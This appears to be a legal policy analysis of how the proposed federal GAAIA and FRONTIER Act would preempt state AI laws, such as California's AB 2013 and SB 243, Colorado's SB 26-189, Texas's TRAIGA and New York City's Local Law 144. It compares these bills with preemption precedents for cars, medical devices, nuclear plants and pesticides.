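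Like the federal bills, the three state laws exclude any model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations from their definition of a frontier model, even if it is dangerous. Without preemption, the states could close this gap by lowering the threshold.

### What would remain after preemption

Trahan's office says GAAIA would "federalize" the three laws, but the draft's wording doesn't cover all of their provisions. GAAIA's ban on state development rules stops at deployment, and many safety incidents happen after that. If a developer lost control of a released model and people were injured, a state rule requiring the developer to report the incident would seem to concern the period that GAAIA leaves to the states.

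A developer would answer that the sponsors clearly meant to replace state incident reporting with a federal system. It could also argue that the state rule obstructs that system, although a company could easily comply with both by reporting within 72 hours. The state has the better argument from the text, even though the draft was supposed to give companies one national standard.

Whistleblower protections also fit this category poorly. Trahan's office includes them among the standards GAAIA would federalize, but a ban on firing an employee regulates how a company treats its staff, not how it trains or tests a model. The classification matters because SB 53 protects some employees who warn of a serious danger even when no one has broken the law, and GAAIA's own protections would not.

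The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem with incident reports by naming them as a subject that states may not regulate. It would also preempt Illinois's audits and the core of all three states' transparency rules. The U.S. House text still leaves some parts of the state laws in doubt.

The federal bill preempts state rules on disclosing a model's characteristics only if the disclosures relate to assessing, monitoring, communicating or mitigating catastrophic risks. New York might therefore still be able to require the basic report on each new model to list the languages the model supports, since that list has little to do with such risks. This would make little practical difference, because the federal bill requires the same list.

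New York forbids a large developer to build or operate a frontier model in the state without a current ownership filing. GAAIA left out such filings, but the FRONTIER Act requires them, with a yearly renewal and a penalty of $10,000 a day, compared with New York's $1,000. Section 9 doesn't mention ownership, but it bars certain registration requirements connected with catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that New York's filing is one of them. New York could reply that the filing isn't covered because a list of shareholders doesn't reduce catastrophic risk, which is probably the more natural reading.

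Section 9 doesn't expressly cover a duty to follow a safety plan, so New York's attorney general might also keep the power to penalize a developer for violating the plan that federal law required it to publish.

Some companies would lose a state duty without gaining the corresponding federal one. Suppose a frontier developer earned $600 million last year but has spent $900 million on AI development over the past three years. California and New York would treat it as a large frontier developer and require a safety plan. The FRONTIER Act would not, because the company hasn't spent $1 billion. Section 9 would still stop the states from requiring it to publish a plan.

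### Tennessee's retreat

Even without a preemption statute, the Trump administration has limited the spread of state laws on frontier models. Tennessee's SB 2171, which is separate from the state's felony law on training chatbots, would have regulated both frontier models and companion chatbots. Ken Yager, the Republican state senator behind the bill, told the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 24, 2026 that it would protect children. Two weeks later he supported an amendment that removed the rules on frontier models.

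*Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, attributes the change to White House intervention. It reports that frontier bills in Nebraska, Florida and Utah also stalled or were amended after federal pressure. In Missouri, a broader bill on AI liability met resistance because the state might lose $900 million in federal broadband money.

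The pressure didn't work in Illinois, where legislators passed SB 315 almost unanimously, with Republican support. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that the state is "pretty independent."

These episodes complicate the argument that Congress must preempt frontier laws to stop fifty states from passing their own. By the summer of 2026 only three had done so, partly because of White House pressure. But a company can't rely on that pressure lasting, because it depends on the administration's priorities and on how much a state needs the money, whereas a statute would bind every state.

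### Training data and AB 2013

AB 2013 applies to many more companies than the frontier laws do. Since January 1, 2026, anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system (one that produces text, images or other content) has had to post a summary of the data used to develop it. The law has no revenue or computation threshold and covers systems released since 2022. It also applies to companies that substantially modify an existing system, such as by fine-tuning it.

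The summary must cover matters such as where the data came from, whether copyright protects any of it, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it includes personal information. The law doesn't forbid any kind of data, and it sets no penalty of its own. California would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

xAI sued California in December 2025 to block AB 2013. The company argued that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets without compensation and compels it to speak, in violation of the Constitution. Unlike the RAISE Act, which lets developers redact trade secrets, AB 2013 has no express exception for them. In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, so it stayed in force.

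xAI's case against AB 2013 doesn't depend on preemption. If xAI eventually won on its constitutional claims, California might have to narrow or abandon the law whatever Congress did. If xAI lost, companies that object to the law would have more reason to want a statute like GAAIA.

GAAIA probably would preempt AB 2013, as Trahan's office says. California could argue that the law regulates only what a company publishes when it offers a product, not how it trains the model. But that argument would also protect the frontier laws' requirements to report on each new model, and a judge would probably consider the subject of the summary that AB 2013 requires, which is how the developer trained the model.

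GAAIA would put little in AB 2013's place. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would run a pilot program to create a template for documenting models and their data, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A template could make disclosures easier to compare, but it wouldn't require anyone to make them. The sponsors want to spare startups, which is a reason to exempt small companies from AB 2013 but not large ones.

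### Whether a data summary is "risk transparency"

The FRONTIER Act appears not to cover AB 2013, though its wording leaves some doubt. Its heading "Frontier AI Risk Transparency" covers disclosures about a model's "training", but only if they relate to "the assessment, monitoring, communication, or mitigation of catastrophic risks".

AB 2013 requires a summary of training data that covers copyright, licensing and personal information. An author might use the summary to learn whether a company trained on her novels, but it would reveal little about whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The law therefore falls outside the subject area the FRONTIER Act would preempt, and it would remain in force.

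A developer could argue that a list of data sources "relates" to catastrophic risk because it might reveal that a model was trained on virology papers, which a safety researcher might find useful. But that reading is so broad that nearly every disclosure about training would relate to catastrophic risk, and the condition would have no effect. The argument also couldn't help the many smaller developers that AB 2013 covers, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk requires a frontier model.

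The sponsors' documents support the narrower reading. In June, Rep. Lori Trahan's office named AB 2013 as a law that GAAIA would preempt. In July, the office described the FRONTIER Act's clause as aimed at "closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gave only the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples.

California could lose this protection if it amended AB 2013 to make frontier developers disclose whether they had removed instructions for growing dangerous viruses from their training data. Section 9 would bar that requirement because the disclosure would be about how a developer reduces catastrophic risk. California could still make the same developers disclose whether they had removed copyrighted novels.

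### Hidden marks in AI-generated content

SB 942 covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users or visitors. California delayed its start to August 2, 2026. A company must provide a free tool that checks whether its system made an image, video or audio file. It must also let users add a visible label and must embed a hidden mark that identifies the content's origin. If it licenses the system to another company, the contract must require that company to preserve the system's ability to add the mark. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

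The checking tool and the visible label are clearly features of a product. The hidden mark is the one GAAIA is most likely to preempt, because Trahan's office says that NIST would develop voluntary standards and the government would not require companies to show where content came from.

A company can often use separate software to add a hidden mark to an image after the model produces it, without changing the model's weights. This is harder when the company publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can leave out the marking software. A lasting mark may then have to come from the model itself. SB 942 requires marks to be extremely difficult to remove where technically feasible, so an open-weight developer could argue that it can comply only through training and that GAAIA protects it from the requirement.

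That argument wouldn't help a company that runs its image generator on its own servers. A court could uphold the duty to add hidden marks for that company and block it for the open-weight developer. The FRONTIER Act would probably allow the duty for both, because the marks identify where content came from and aren't a disclosure about catastrophic risk.

### Section 7153 and the buyer of a hiring tool

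Section 7153 of California's privacy regulations covers tools that businesses use for significant decisions about people, such as hiring. A business that trains such a tool on personal information and supplies it to another business must also supply the facts that business needs for its own risk assessment. In the earlier hiring example, the company that fine-tuned the model on past applicants would have to give the employer those facts.

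This duty is more likely to survive GAAIA than Bullock or Chilson suggests, because it applies when one business supplies a finished tool to another and helps the buyer judge how to use it. It doesn't restrict what the seller does during training. A related California rule requires businesses to assess privacy risks before they use personal information to train certain decision tools. That rule is more vulnerable to preemption because it regulates a step before deployment.

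The FRONTIER Act would leave both rules in place, since neither concerns catastrophic risk. If GAAIA displaced section 7153, an employer would still have to obey state laws against discriminatory hiring, but would have less information about why its tool ranked applicants as it did. The employer could ask the seller to promise that information in the contract, though a small employer might have little power to insist.

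## State laws that bind both makers and users of AI

Colorado and Texas regulate both companies that build AI tools and companies that use them. Idaho and California regulate chatbots, Illinois and New York City regulate hiring software, and Tennessee lets people sue the makers of voice-copying tools. Bullock thinks GAAIA would "almost certainly" preempt the Colorado and Texas laws and might preempt Idaho's. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* argues that all three laws would largely survive.

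A preemption clause can remove one section of a state law and leave the rest, so these laws are easier to analyze one duty at a time. In the earlier hiring example, a lab trains a general-purpose model, a startup uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer uses the tool.

### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, loans, housing or health care. Developers of these systems had to "use reasonable care to protect consumers" from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination "arising from the intended and contracted uses" of the system. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful unequal treatment or impact based on race, sex, age, disability and similar traits.

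The developer also had to give deployers a summary of the types of training data and describe how it had tested the system before supplying it and how it had checked its data sources for bias. If it discovered that a system in use had probably discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and the deployers it knew of.

Deployers had a similar duty of care. Most also had to run a risk-management program and assess each system's impact every year. They had to tell people when a system would help decide their case, and let them appeal a decision that went against them.

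The act defined a developer as anyone who develops or substantially modifies an AI *system*. *Colorado 2024 SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) would have extended the definition to anyone who develops or substantially modifies a "general purpose artificial intelligence model". Those words aren't in the final act, which suggests that legislators considered covering labs directly and decided against it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini concluded that most of the act's requirements did not apply to general-purpose systems.

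xAI disagreed. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) states that its general-purpose model, Grok, is a high-risk system because people rely on it for important decisions. It adds that personnel staff can use Grok to screen résumés and that mortgage brokers can use it to speed up underwriting.

The act's wording gives some support to xAI's broad reading. It exempted chatbots with a policy against discriminatory or harmful content, but not when they were a substantial factor in an important decision. However, the duty of care covered only intended and contracted uses, so a lab that had neither promoted its model for hiring nor agreed to that use would have had little to do to comply. xAI also had a reason to read the act this way, because it had to show that the act applied to it before it could sue.

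Colorado has replaced the act, but another state could copy its duty of care. Under a facial test, GAAIA would leave that duty in place because the duty concerned AI systems. The act also left companies free to carry out "research, testing, and development activities" on a system or model before release, except for tests in real-world conditions.

A functional test could give a different result for a startup that fine-tuned its model on past hiring decisions. Written instructions don't reliably remove hiring bias, so reasonable care might have required the startup to choose different training data. GAAIA might then preempt the duty for that startup. A startup that rented its model and wrote only the instructions would not be developing a model as GAAIA defines it, so the duty would still bind it.

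### The suits by xAI and the Justice Department

xAI's complaint and the Justice Department's both described what the companies would have to change, which is the evidence a court would need to apply a functional test. Neither complaint relied on a federal preemption statute, since Congress had not passed one.

According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026), xAI argued that the act would force it to alter Grok's "training, fine-tuning, system prompts, and outputs". If GAAIA had been in force, the references to training and fine-tuning would have helped xAI. The reference to system prompts would have helped Colorado, because a system prompt is not part of a model, and xAI would have had to show that rewriting the prompt was not enough to comply.

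xAI's other arguments were that the act regulated conduct outside Colorado, was too vague, and treated people unequally. The Justice Department (2026) joined only the last of these. It objected that companies had to prevent even unintentional disparities between groups, while the act exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), quotes the department's claim that the act would press deployers to "adjust their AI systems" while using them. That claim makes the act sound more like a law on use than xAI's account does.

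The court order blocking enforcement also covers any replacement law that Colorado passed in the same legislative session. The attorney general may not act on violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction or within 14 days after the ruling. xAI doesn't have to make that request until 28 days after Colorado finishes its rules for the new law.

The attorney general has until January 1, 2027 to adopt those rules, and the new law takes effect the same day. As of mid-November 2026, the court's docket showed no request for an injunction. Colorado may therefore be unable to enforce its new law for the first weeks or months, even without any preemption by Congress.

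### What Colorado kept

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on May 14, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it dropped the duties of care, the risk assessments and the notices to the attorney general. It also has no exemption for discrimination meant to increase diversity, so xAI and the Justice Department will have to revise at least part of their case.

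The new law covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people. The developer of such a tool must give each deployer:

- a statement of the tool's intended uses and its known harmful uses
- a description of "the categories of data, including personal data, used to train" it, "to the extent known"
- its known limitations and risks
- instructions for using it, monitoring it and having people review its decisions
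- the information the deployer needs to explain decisions to the people they affect

The developer must also tell deployers about significant updates, including changes to a model's weights that are likely to affect the tool's results. Deployers must tell people that they use such a tool. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The person can then correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision.

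These duties affect the companies in the hiring example differently:

- **The lab** usually owes nothing if it offers a general-purpose chatbot, doesn't market or configure it for such decisions, and forbids customers to use it for them. If it markets its model as a component of hiring tools, it counts as a developer.
- **The startup** is a developer whether it fine-tuned the model or only wrote instructions for it.
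- **The employer** is a deployer. If it built a tool only for its own use, it would still be a deployer but not a developer.

Even a lab that counts as a developer may have to provide few documents. The law requires them for a tool "developed by the developer", and the lab could argue that the startup developed the tool. A lab can also avoid the law without changing its model, by changing its marketing and its usage policy. This is good evidence that the law doesn't regulate model development, even under a functional test.

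Colorado's duty to describe training data is the one most at risk of preemption, though it would probably survive. If a judge thought that AB 2013, California's law on training data summaries, regulated model development, the judge might see this duty the same way. But Colorado's description goes to a business that uses the tool and helps it use the tool properly, much like the facts that California's section 7153 requires. The developer also has to describe only what it knows, so it doesn't have to train differently or keep new records of its data.

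*A Missing Word* accepts that GAAIA might protect some makers of components from the Colorado law, but says that most of the developers the Colorado law covers don't build models. That seems right. The FRONTIER Act would leave the whole Colorado law in place, because that law's requirements have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

The 2024 act's duty to report discrimination might have fallen under that bill's ban on state incident reports, but Colorado has dropped the duty.

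### Texas's bans on building for a purpose

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, or TRAIGA, took effect on January 1, 2026. Unlike Colorado's laws, it mostly forbids building or using AI for bad purposes. No one may "develop or deploy" a system with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Another provision forbids developing or distributing a system whose sole purpose is to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. That provision also covers systems that describe sexual conduct while impersonating a child.

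Bullock calls TRAIGA's bans "development-focused". *A Missing Word* replies that the bans apply to AI systems rather than models, and quotes a provision that stops the attorney general from seeking civil penalties "for an artificial intelligence system that has not been deployed". It concludes that TRAIGA forbids any enforcement against model development.

That goes further than the quoted words, which mention only civil penalties. Those words alone would not prevent the attorney general from seeking an injunction against a developer. They also delay a penalty without changing the offense, so once someone has deployed the system, Texas could punish its developer for having built it with a forbidden purpose.

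The bans on developing AI systems would probably survive a facial test, because GAAIA defines "system" and "model" separately. They would be more vulnerable under a functional test. For example, a person who fine-tunes an image model solely to produce child abuse images is building a system by changing a model's weights. If done before release, this counts as model development under GAAIA, and TRAIGA forbids it outright.

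A court could hold that GAAIA preempts the word "develop" in that situation but not "deploy" or "distribute". Texas could then act as soon as the person made the model available. It could also act earlier under its general laws on child abuse material, if the person had such images in the training data or had produced any. Preempting "develop" would matter more for a model built to encourage suicide, because there may be no general law against merely training one.

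TRAIGA's intent requirement keeps the gap small. A lab that trains an ordinary chatbot doesn't violate the act if the chatbot unexpectedly gives dangerous advice, so the act gives the lab little reason to change its training. The FRONTIER Act would leave all these bans in force because they fall outside its three subject areas.

### Chatbots in Idaho and California

The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026) takes effect on July 1, 2027. It binds the "operator" of a chatbot, defined as a person who makes the service available to the public. The operator must have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide, including reasonable efforts to refer them to a crisis service. It must also tell users that they are talking to AI if they might reasonably think otherwise.

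The act gives minors more protection. An operator must "institute reasonable measures" to prevent the chatbot from producing sexual images, claiming to be human, simulating emotional dependence or role-playing a romance between an adult and a child. The operator may not give minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable times to keep them engaged. It must also offer privacy and account controls, including some for parents.

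The act doesn't make a model's developer liable when a "third-party operator" offers a chatbot that breaks the rules. An earlier version of the bill protected the developer only if a third party had *developed* the system. If a lab built an entire chatbot for a toy company to offer under its own name, the earlier wording might have left the lab liable for violations, but under the final wording only the toy company is liable.

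The exemption doesn't help a lab that offers its own chatbot, because the lab is then the operator. Even so, the lab only has to take "reasonable measures", and it can choose filters, instructions or further training. In the *SAFE-Teen* tests, instructions alone prevented most failures involving emotional dependence. A court would have trouble finding that companies can comply only by retraining a model.

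Idaho's act should therefore survive GAAIA under a facial test, and probably under a functional one. Preemption would become more likely if the attorney general treated an operator's measures as unreasonable whenever its chatbot made a single bad statement, because operators might then need better-trained models. The FRONTIER Act would expressly preserve Idaho's protections for minors, and the rules for adults are not among the subjects it preempts.

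California's SB 243 has covered companion chatbots since January 1, 2026. Its main rule bars operators from letting such a chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains "a protocol for preventing the production" of content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring at-risk users to crisis services. For users it knows to be minors, the operator must also provide break reminders at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

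Like the sales ban in *Harris*, the main rule puts a condition on offering a product. But the condition is to have and follow a protocol for running the chatbot, which a startup can do without training a model, so the rule would probably survive a functional test. However, SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue, so courts in many separate cases might decide how much an operator's protocol has to prevent. Under Idaho's act, only the attorney general can seek penalties.

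One section of SB 243 could conflict with the FRONTIER Act, even though the Act is the narrower of the two bills on most subjects. From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services. A lab that runs its own chatbot could argue that this is a report on safety incidents, which the Act reserves to federal law.

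California could reply that a referral is not an incident, because it shows that a safeguard worked. The state has the better argument, but Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the preemption of incident-reporting rules to those on catastrophic risks. GAAIA would not affect the annual report, because the report concerns events long after deployment.

### Hiring tools in Illinois and New York City

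Illinois's HB 3773 added rules on AI to the state's Human Rights Act, effective January 1, 2026. An employer may not "use artificial intelligence that has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" in hiring, promotion, firing and other decisions about staff. It also may not use zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait, and it must tell people when it uses AI in these decisions.

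The startup and the lab have no duties under HB 3773, but it may still affect them, because an employer that risks a lawsuit will want a fairer tool. ARI's argument about bias is strongest here, but the employer can comply without repairing the model, for example by changing suppliers. Under a functional test, the pressure on the startup would probably count as an ordinary effect of selling to regulated customers.

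Even if a court disagreed, Illinois would lose little beyond the notice requirement and the specific rule on zip codes. The Human Rights Act already forbids employers to discriminate, whether or not they use software, and GAAIA preserves generally applicable civil rights laws.

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closer to regulating how companies build tools. An employer in the city may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The audit compares how often the tool selects or favorably scores people of different sexes, races and ethnicities.

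Local Law 144 would probably survive GAAIA. A startup could argue that the city has made testing a condition of selling its tool, much like the hypothetical ban on offering untested models. But the law doesn't require anyone to test a model before release. An auditor can use records from employers that already have the tool. The law also sets no pass mark, so a biased result doesn't in itself force the startup to retrain anything. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't affect Local Law 144 because the audit isn't about catastrophic risk.

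### Tennessee and the makers of voice tools

Tennessee's ELVIS Act forbids people to imitate a singer without permission. It also makes a person liable for distributing or otherwise making available an algorithm, software or other tool "the primary purpose or function of which" is to produce someone's voice or likeness without authorization.

That clause would cover a developer who fine-tuned an audio model to sing like one particular artist and published the weights without her permission. It would probably not cover a general music generator, which has many other uses. A user who published an imitation made with the generator could still be liable under the rest of the act.

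Tennessee makes the developer of the single-artist model liable for releasing it, not for training it. Publishing weights counts as deployment under GAAIA, so Tennessee's clause on tools survives a facial test.

The clause on tools would probably survive a functional test too. It doesn't force developers to change their training, although ARI argues that laws against imitation do. Developers can get permission or keep the model private, and Tennessee doesn't tell them how to train the models they release. In this respect the clause resembles the state bans on slaughtering horses.

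The FRONTIER Act would also leave the clause alone, because voice copying isn't one of the bill's three subjects.

### A law on use alone

By contrast, a rule in Colorado's insurance law applies to insurers but not to the companies that supply their models. It forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or algorithms and predictive models based on such data, in ways that unfairly discriminate. Senate Bill 26-189 treats insurers covered by this law as complying with the bill's rules when they sell and administer insurance, but not when they hire staff.

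An insurer that trained its own pricing model could not use GAAIA to escape the ban on discrimination. GAAIA would keep the state from regulating how the insurer trained the model, but would not give the insurer a right to set prices with it. The insurer could comply by changing its prices or using a different method. The ban would survive both tests under GAAIA and would also survive the FRONTIER Act.

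### When only one section falls

Part of the disagreement between Bullock and *A Missing Word* comes from treating each law as a whole. Bullock lists the Colorado replacement among the measures GAAIA would preempt but does not say which sections he means, and *A Missing Word* objects that GAAIA would not preempt "the entirety" of the law. The table separates the main provisions. No court has interpreted either federal text, so the entries are predictions.

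| State law or section | GAAIA, facial test | GAAIA, functional test | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act, developers' duty of care (replaced) | Survives | At risk for companies that train or fine-tune | Survives |
| Colorado SB 26-189, description of training data | Uncertain | Probably survives | Survives |
| Colorado SB 26-189, other duties | Survives | Survives | Survives |
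| Texas TRAIGA, bans on developing | Probably survive | At risk before a model's release | Survive |
| Texas TRAIGA, bans on deploying or distributing | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Idaho Conversational AI Safety Act | Survives | Probably survives | Survives |
| California SB 243, crisis protocol and protections for minors | Survive | Probably survive | Survive |
| California SB 243, annual report | Survives | Survives | Probably survives |
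| Illinois HB 3773 | Survives | Probably survives | Survives |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Survives | Probably survives | Survives |
| Tennessee ELVIS Act, makers of tools | Survives | Probably survives | Survives |
| Colorado insurance law | Survives | Survives | Survives |

If a court found one section of a law preempted, it would apply state law to decide whether the rest could work without it. For these laws, the rest usually would. Texas could still ban distributing a system even if it could not ban developing it, and Colorado could still require employers to tell applicants that software was used in rejecting them.

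Some sections depend on others, however. When a Colorado employer uses an AI tool to help reject someone, it must let that person request details of the personal data involved, but it has to supply them only "to the extent the deployer receives the necessary information from the developer". If GAAIA preempted the developer's duty to describe its data, the employer's duty would remain in force, but the person might get a much less useful answer.

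Federal law would not fill the gap. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, notes that GAAIA's requirements would not apply to most companies that use AI in their daily work. Federal law would also usually not require the startup that built the hiring tool to explain it to the employer. A rejected applicant might have to sue to find out what data the startup had used.

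## Older federal laws that separate making a product from using it

Congress has divided authority over other products roughly as GAAIA would divide it for AI. Federal agencies set rules for building cars and medical devices, while states set rules for drivers and doctors. Congress has also divided authority over nuclear plants and pesticides. All four divisions have lasted for decades, though companies and injured people have often gone to court over where the boundary lies.

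| Product | Federal rules | State rules | When federal law displaces a state rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Design and equipment | Driver licensing and traffic law | A federal standard covers the same aspect of the car's performance |
| Medical devices | Safety, effectiveness and labeling | Medical practice | The state rule differs from, or adds to, a federal requirement for the device |
| Nuclear plants | Radiation safety | Need for a plant, its cost and site, electricity rates | The state is regulating to protect people from radiation |
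| Pesticides | Registration, labels and packaging | Sale and use | A state labeling rule differs from, or adds to, the federal one |
| AI models under GAAIA | Safety plans, audits and incident reports, mainly for large frontier developers | Use of AI, generally applicable law and lawsuits | For three years, whether or not a federal rule covers the subject |

### Cars, and cars that drive themselves

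The 1966 car safety law overrides a state design rule only while a federal standard covers the same aspect of performance. Even then, the state may keep a rule identical to the federal one.

The best-known dispute was about airbags. A 1984 federal standard required carmakers to put passive restraints, such as airbags, in some of their new cars, starting with 10 percent of 1987 models. Alexis Geier was driving a 1987 Honda Accord without an airbag when she hit a tree. She was seriously injured despite wearing her seat belt, and she sued Honda for leaving out the airbag.

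In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled five to four against Geier. The statute's savings clause kept her suit outside the preemption clause, but the suit still conflicted with the federal standard. The Department of Transportation had deliberately sought a mix of devices, introduced gradually, because it feared a public backlash against airbags and wanted to compare the alternatives. A verdict against Honda would have imposed the all-airbag rule that the department had rejected.

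The outcome would have been different if the standard had set only a minimum. As an example, the Court said a suit over missing antilock brakes could go ahead because the federal brake standard was a minimum. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), a passenger had died in a minivan seat that had only a lap belt. A later version of the same federal standard let carmakers install either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt, but the Supreme Court allowed the suit because preserving that choice was not an important aim of the standard.

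Driverless cars are hard to fit into the division between making a product and using it because the vehicle is also the driver. A state can require a person to pass a driving test without affecting the design of any car. If it gives the same test to software, it is testing the product, and a company whose car fails may have to retrain a model. State rules that require driverless cars to obey traffic laws therefore regulate both driving and design.

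Fu and Phillips-Robins list self-driving cars among the uses of AI where states have traditional advantages. The 1966 statute fits that view fairly well, because its preemption clause would override a state's rule on how well software must drive only if a federal standard covered the same thing.

### Medical devices

Until 1976, Congress left new medical devices largely to the states. In 1970, California began requiring approval before devices could be sold. Then the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to serious infections and several deaths, led to thousands of lawsuits. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 put the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in charge of reviewing devices. They also barred states from imposing any "requirement" on a device's safety or effectiveness that differed from federal requirements. States continued to license doctors and hear malpractice suits.

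In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the Supreme Court decided whether a lawsuit could impose such a requirement. A doctor had inflated a Medtronic catheter in Charles Riegel's artery to a pressure of 10 atmospheres, although the label set a limit of eight and warned against using the catheter in arteries like his. The catheter burst, and Riegel sued Medtronic, arguing that the company had designed, labeled and made it badly.

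The Court held that the 1976 law blocked his claims. The FDA had approved this catheter and its label after a type of review that averages 1,200 hours. A jury that found the design unsafe would be requiring a different catheter from the one the FDA had approved. The Court added that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not those it helped. State law would still have governed a malpractice claim against the doctor, because that claim would have been about how he used the catheter.

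Few devices receive this much protection. In 2005 the FDA gave full approval to 32 devices and let 3,148 others onto the market because they were substantially equivalent to older ones. The Court had earlier allowed injury suits over a device that entered the market by the second route, in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), because the FDA had checked the device's similarity to other devices and not its safety.

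### Nuclear plants

The federal government had a monopoly on nuclear technology until 1954, when Congress let private companies build and run reactors under federal licenses. Federal regulators took charge of radiation safety. States kept their existing powers over electric utilities, including the power to decide whether a new plant was needed and what customers should pay.

California tested this division in 1976 by banning new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. Two utilities sued, arguing that the state was regulating reactor construction because of safety fears. In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the ban. Federal law let states regulate nuclear plants "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards", and the Court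 accepted California's explanation that its purpose was economic. Without permanent disposal, reactors could run out of room for spent fuel and have to shut down, which made nuclear power a risky investment.

The waste problem also raised safety concerns, so the result depended on which reason the Court accepted. Tarlock (1983), a law professor, approved of the outcome but criticized the Court for giving little useful guidance on preemption.

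California could not use the same argument to save a rule on AI training, because GAAIA would bar state rules on model development whatever their purpose. A state's power over data centers is the closer parallel. The White House framework would leave states their zoning powers, so a state could stop a company from building a data center because of the electricity the center would need. That would affect AI development, but the company could train the same model in another state.

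### Pesticides

The division is clearest in the federal pesticide statute. States may regulate the "sale or use" of a pesticide that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered, and may ban it, but they may not impose labeling or packaging requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones.

In *Bates et al. v. Dow Agrosciences LLC* (2005), 29 Texas peanut farmers said Dow's weed killer Strongarm had damaged their crops. On the label, Dow recommended it for all areas where peanuts are grown, but the farmers said it stunted peanuts in alkaline soil like theirs. A lower court rejected their claims because a verdict against Dow would "induce" the company to change its label.

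The Supreme Court called this test "unquestionably overbroad". It said that a requirement is a rule a company must obey, and that a verdict that merely motivates an optional decision is not a requirement. The farmers could sue over defective design and careless testing, because those duties did not govern what Dow printed on the label. Their claims about false statements on the label could survive only if state law imposed the same requirements as federal law.

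*Bates* is a better precedent for Chilson's argument against Bullock's functional test than any he cites. The Court said that a state ban on selling a pesticide might push its manufacturer to change the label, but would not be a labeling requirement. The pesticide statute expressly leaves sales to the states, and GAAIA would likewise preserve state laws on offering and using AI products. That makes *Bates* a closer precedent than *Harris*, which struck down California's ban on selling certain meat and seems to support Bullock's test.

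*Bates* suggests that a state's rule on self-harm would not regulate development if a lab could comply by using filters but chose to retrain its model. The case helps the state less if retraining is the only way to comply. A court also would not have to follow *Bates*, because GAAIA uses the word "regulating" instead of "requirements".

The Court returned to the pesticide statute in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. John Durnell had used the weed killer Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Court ruled against him, seven to two, on June 25, 2026. The EPA had repeatedly concluded that Roundup's main ingredient was not likely to cause cancer, and required Monsanto to use the label the agency had approved.

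According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the jury had rejected Durnell's claims of defective design and negligence, so the ruling defeated the only claim he had won. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in dissent that the majority had put national uniformity ahead of protecting consumers, News From The States reported.

The majority noted that Missouri could still ban Roundup completely. A state can therefore forbid the product but cannot make its manufacturer add a warning. ARI criticizes GAAIA for much the same effect on hiring tools.

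### Whether federal standards came first

In all four cases, federal agencies had authority to set binding rules by the time Congress displaced the states, though they had not always written them yet:

- **Cars:** The 1966 statute took effect standard by standard, so states kept their authority over each aspect of performance until a federal standard covered it.
- **Medical devices:** Congress gave the FDA its new powers in the same law that restricted the states. As *Lohr* showed, a manufacturer escapes state injury suits only where the FDA has imposed requirements specific to its device.
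- **Nuclear plants:** A federal commission had controlled the technology since 1946, before any private company could own a reactor.
- **Pesticides:** Federal labeling law dates from 1910 and registration from 1947. The limit on state labeling rules came in 1972, when Congress greatly strengthened the federal system.

The pesticide cases show that preemption can depend closely on what an agency does. In 1979, the EPA stopped routinely checking whether pesticides worked, so it had never judged the claim that Strongarm suited all peanut fields. But it had examined Roundup's cancer risk many times. In *Durnell*, the Court relied on this difference to explain why the farmers' suit over Strongarm could survive when Durnell's could not.

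GAAIA would put much less federal regulation in place before restricting the states. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, CAISI would write voluntary standards. The draft's binding duties rely on the companies' own safety plans and on private verifiers, and no agency would approve a model before release.

Congress could copy the car statute and preempt a state rule only while a binding federal standard covered the same aspect of development for the same company. California could then keep AB 2013, its law on training data summaries, until a federal agency required something similar. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this approach, but it matches preemption to federal duties by subject rather than by company.

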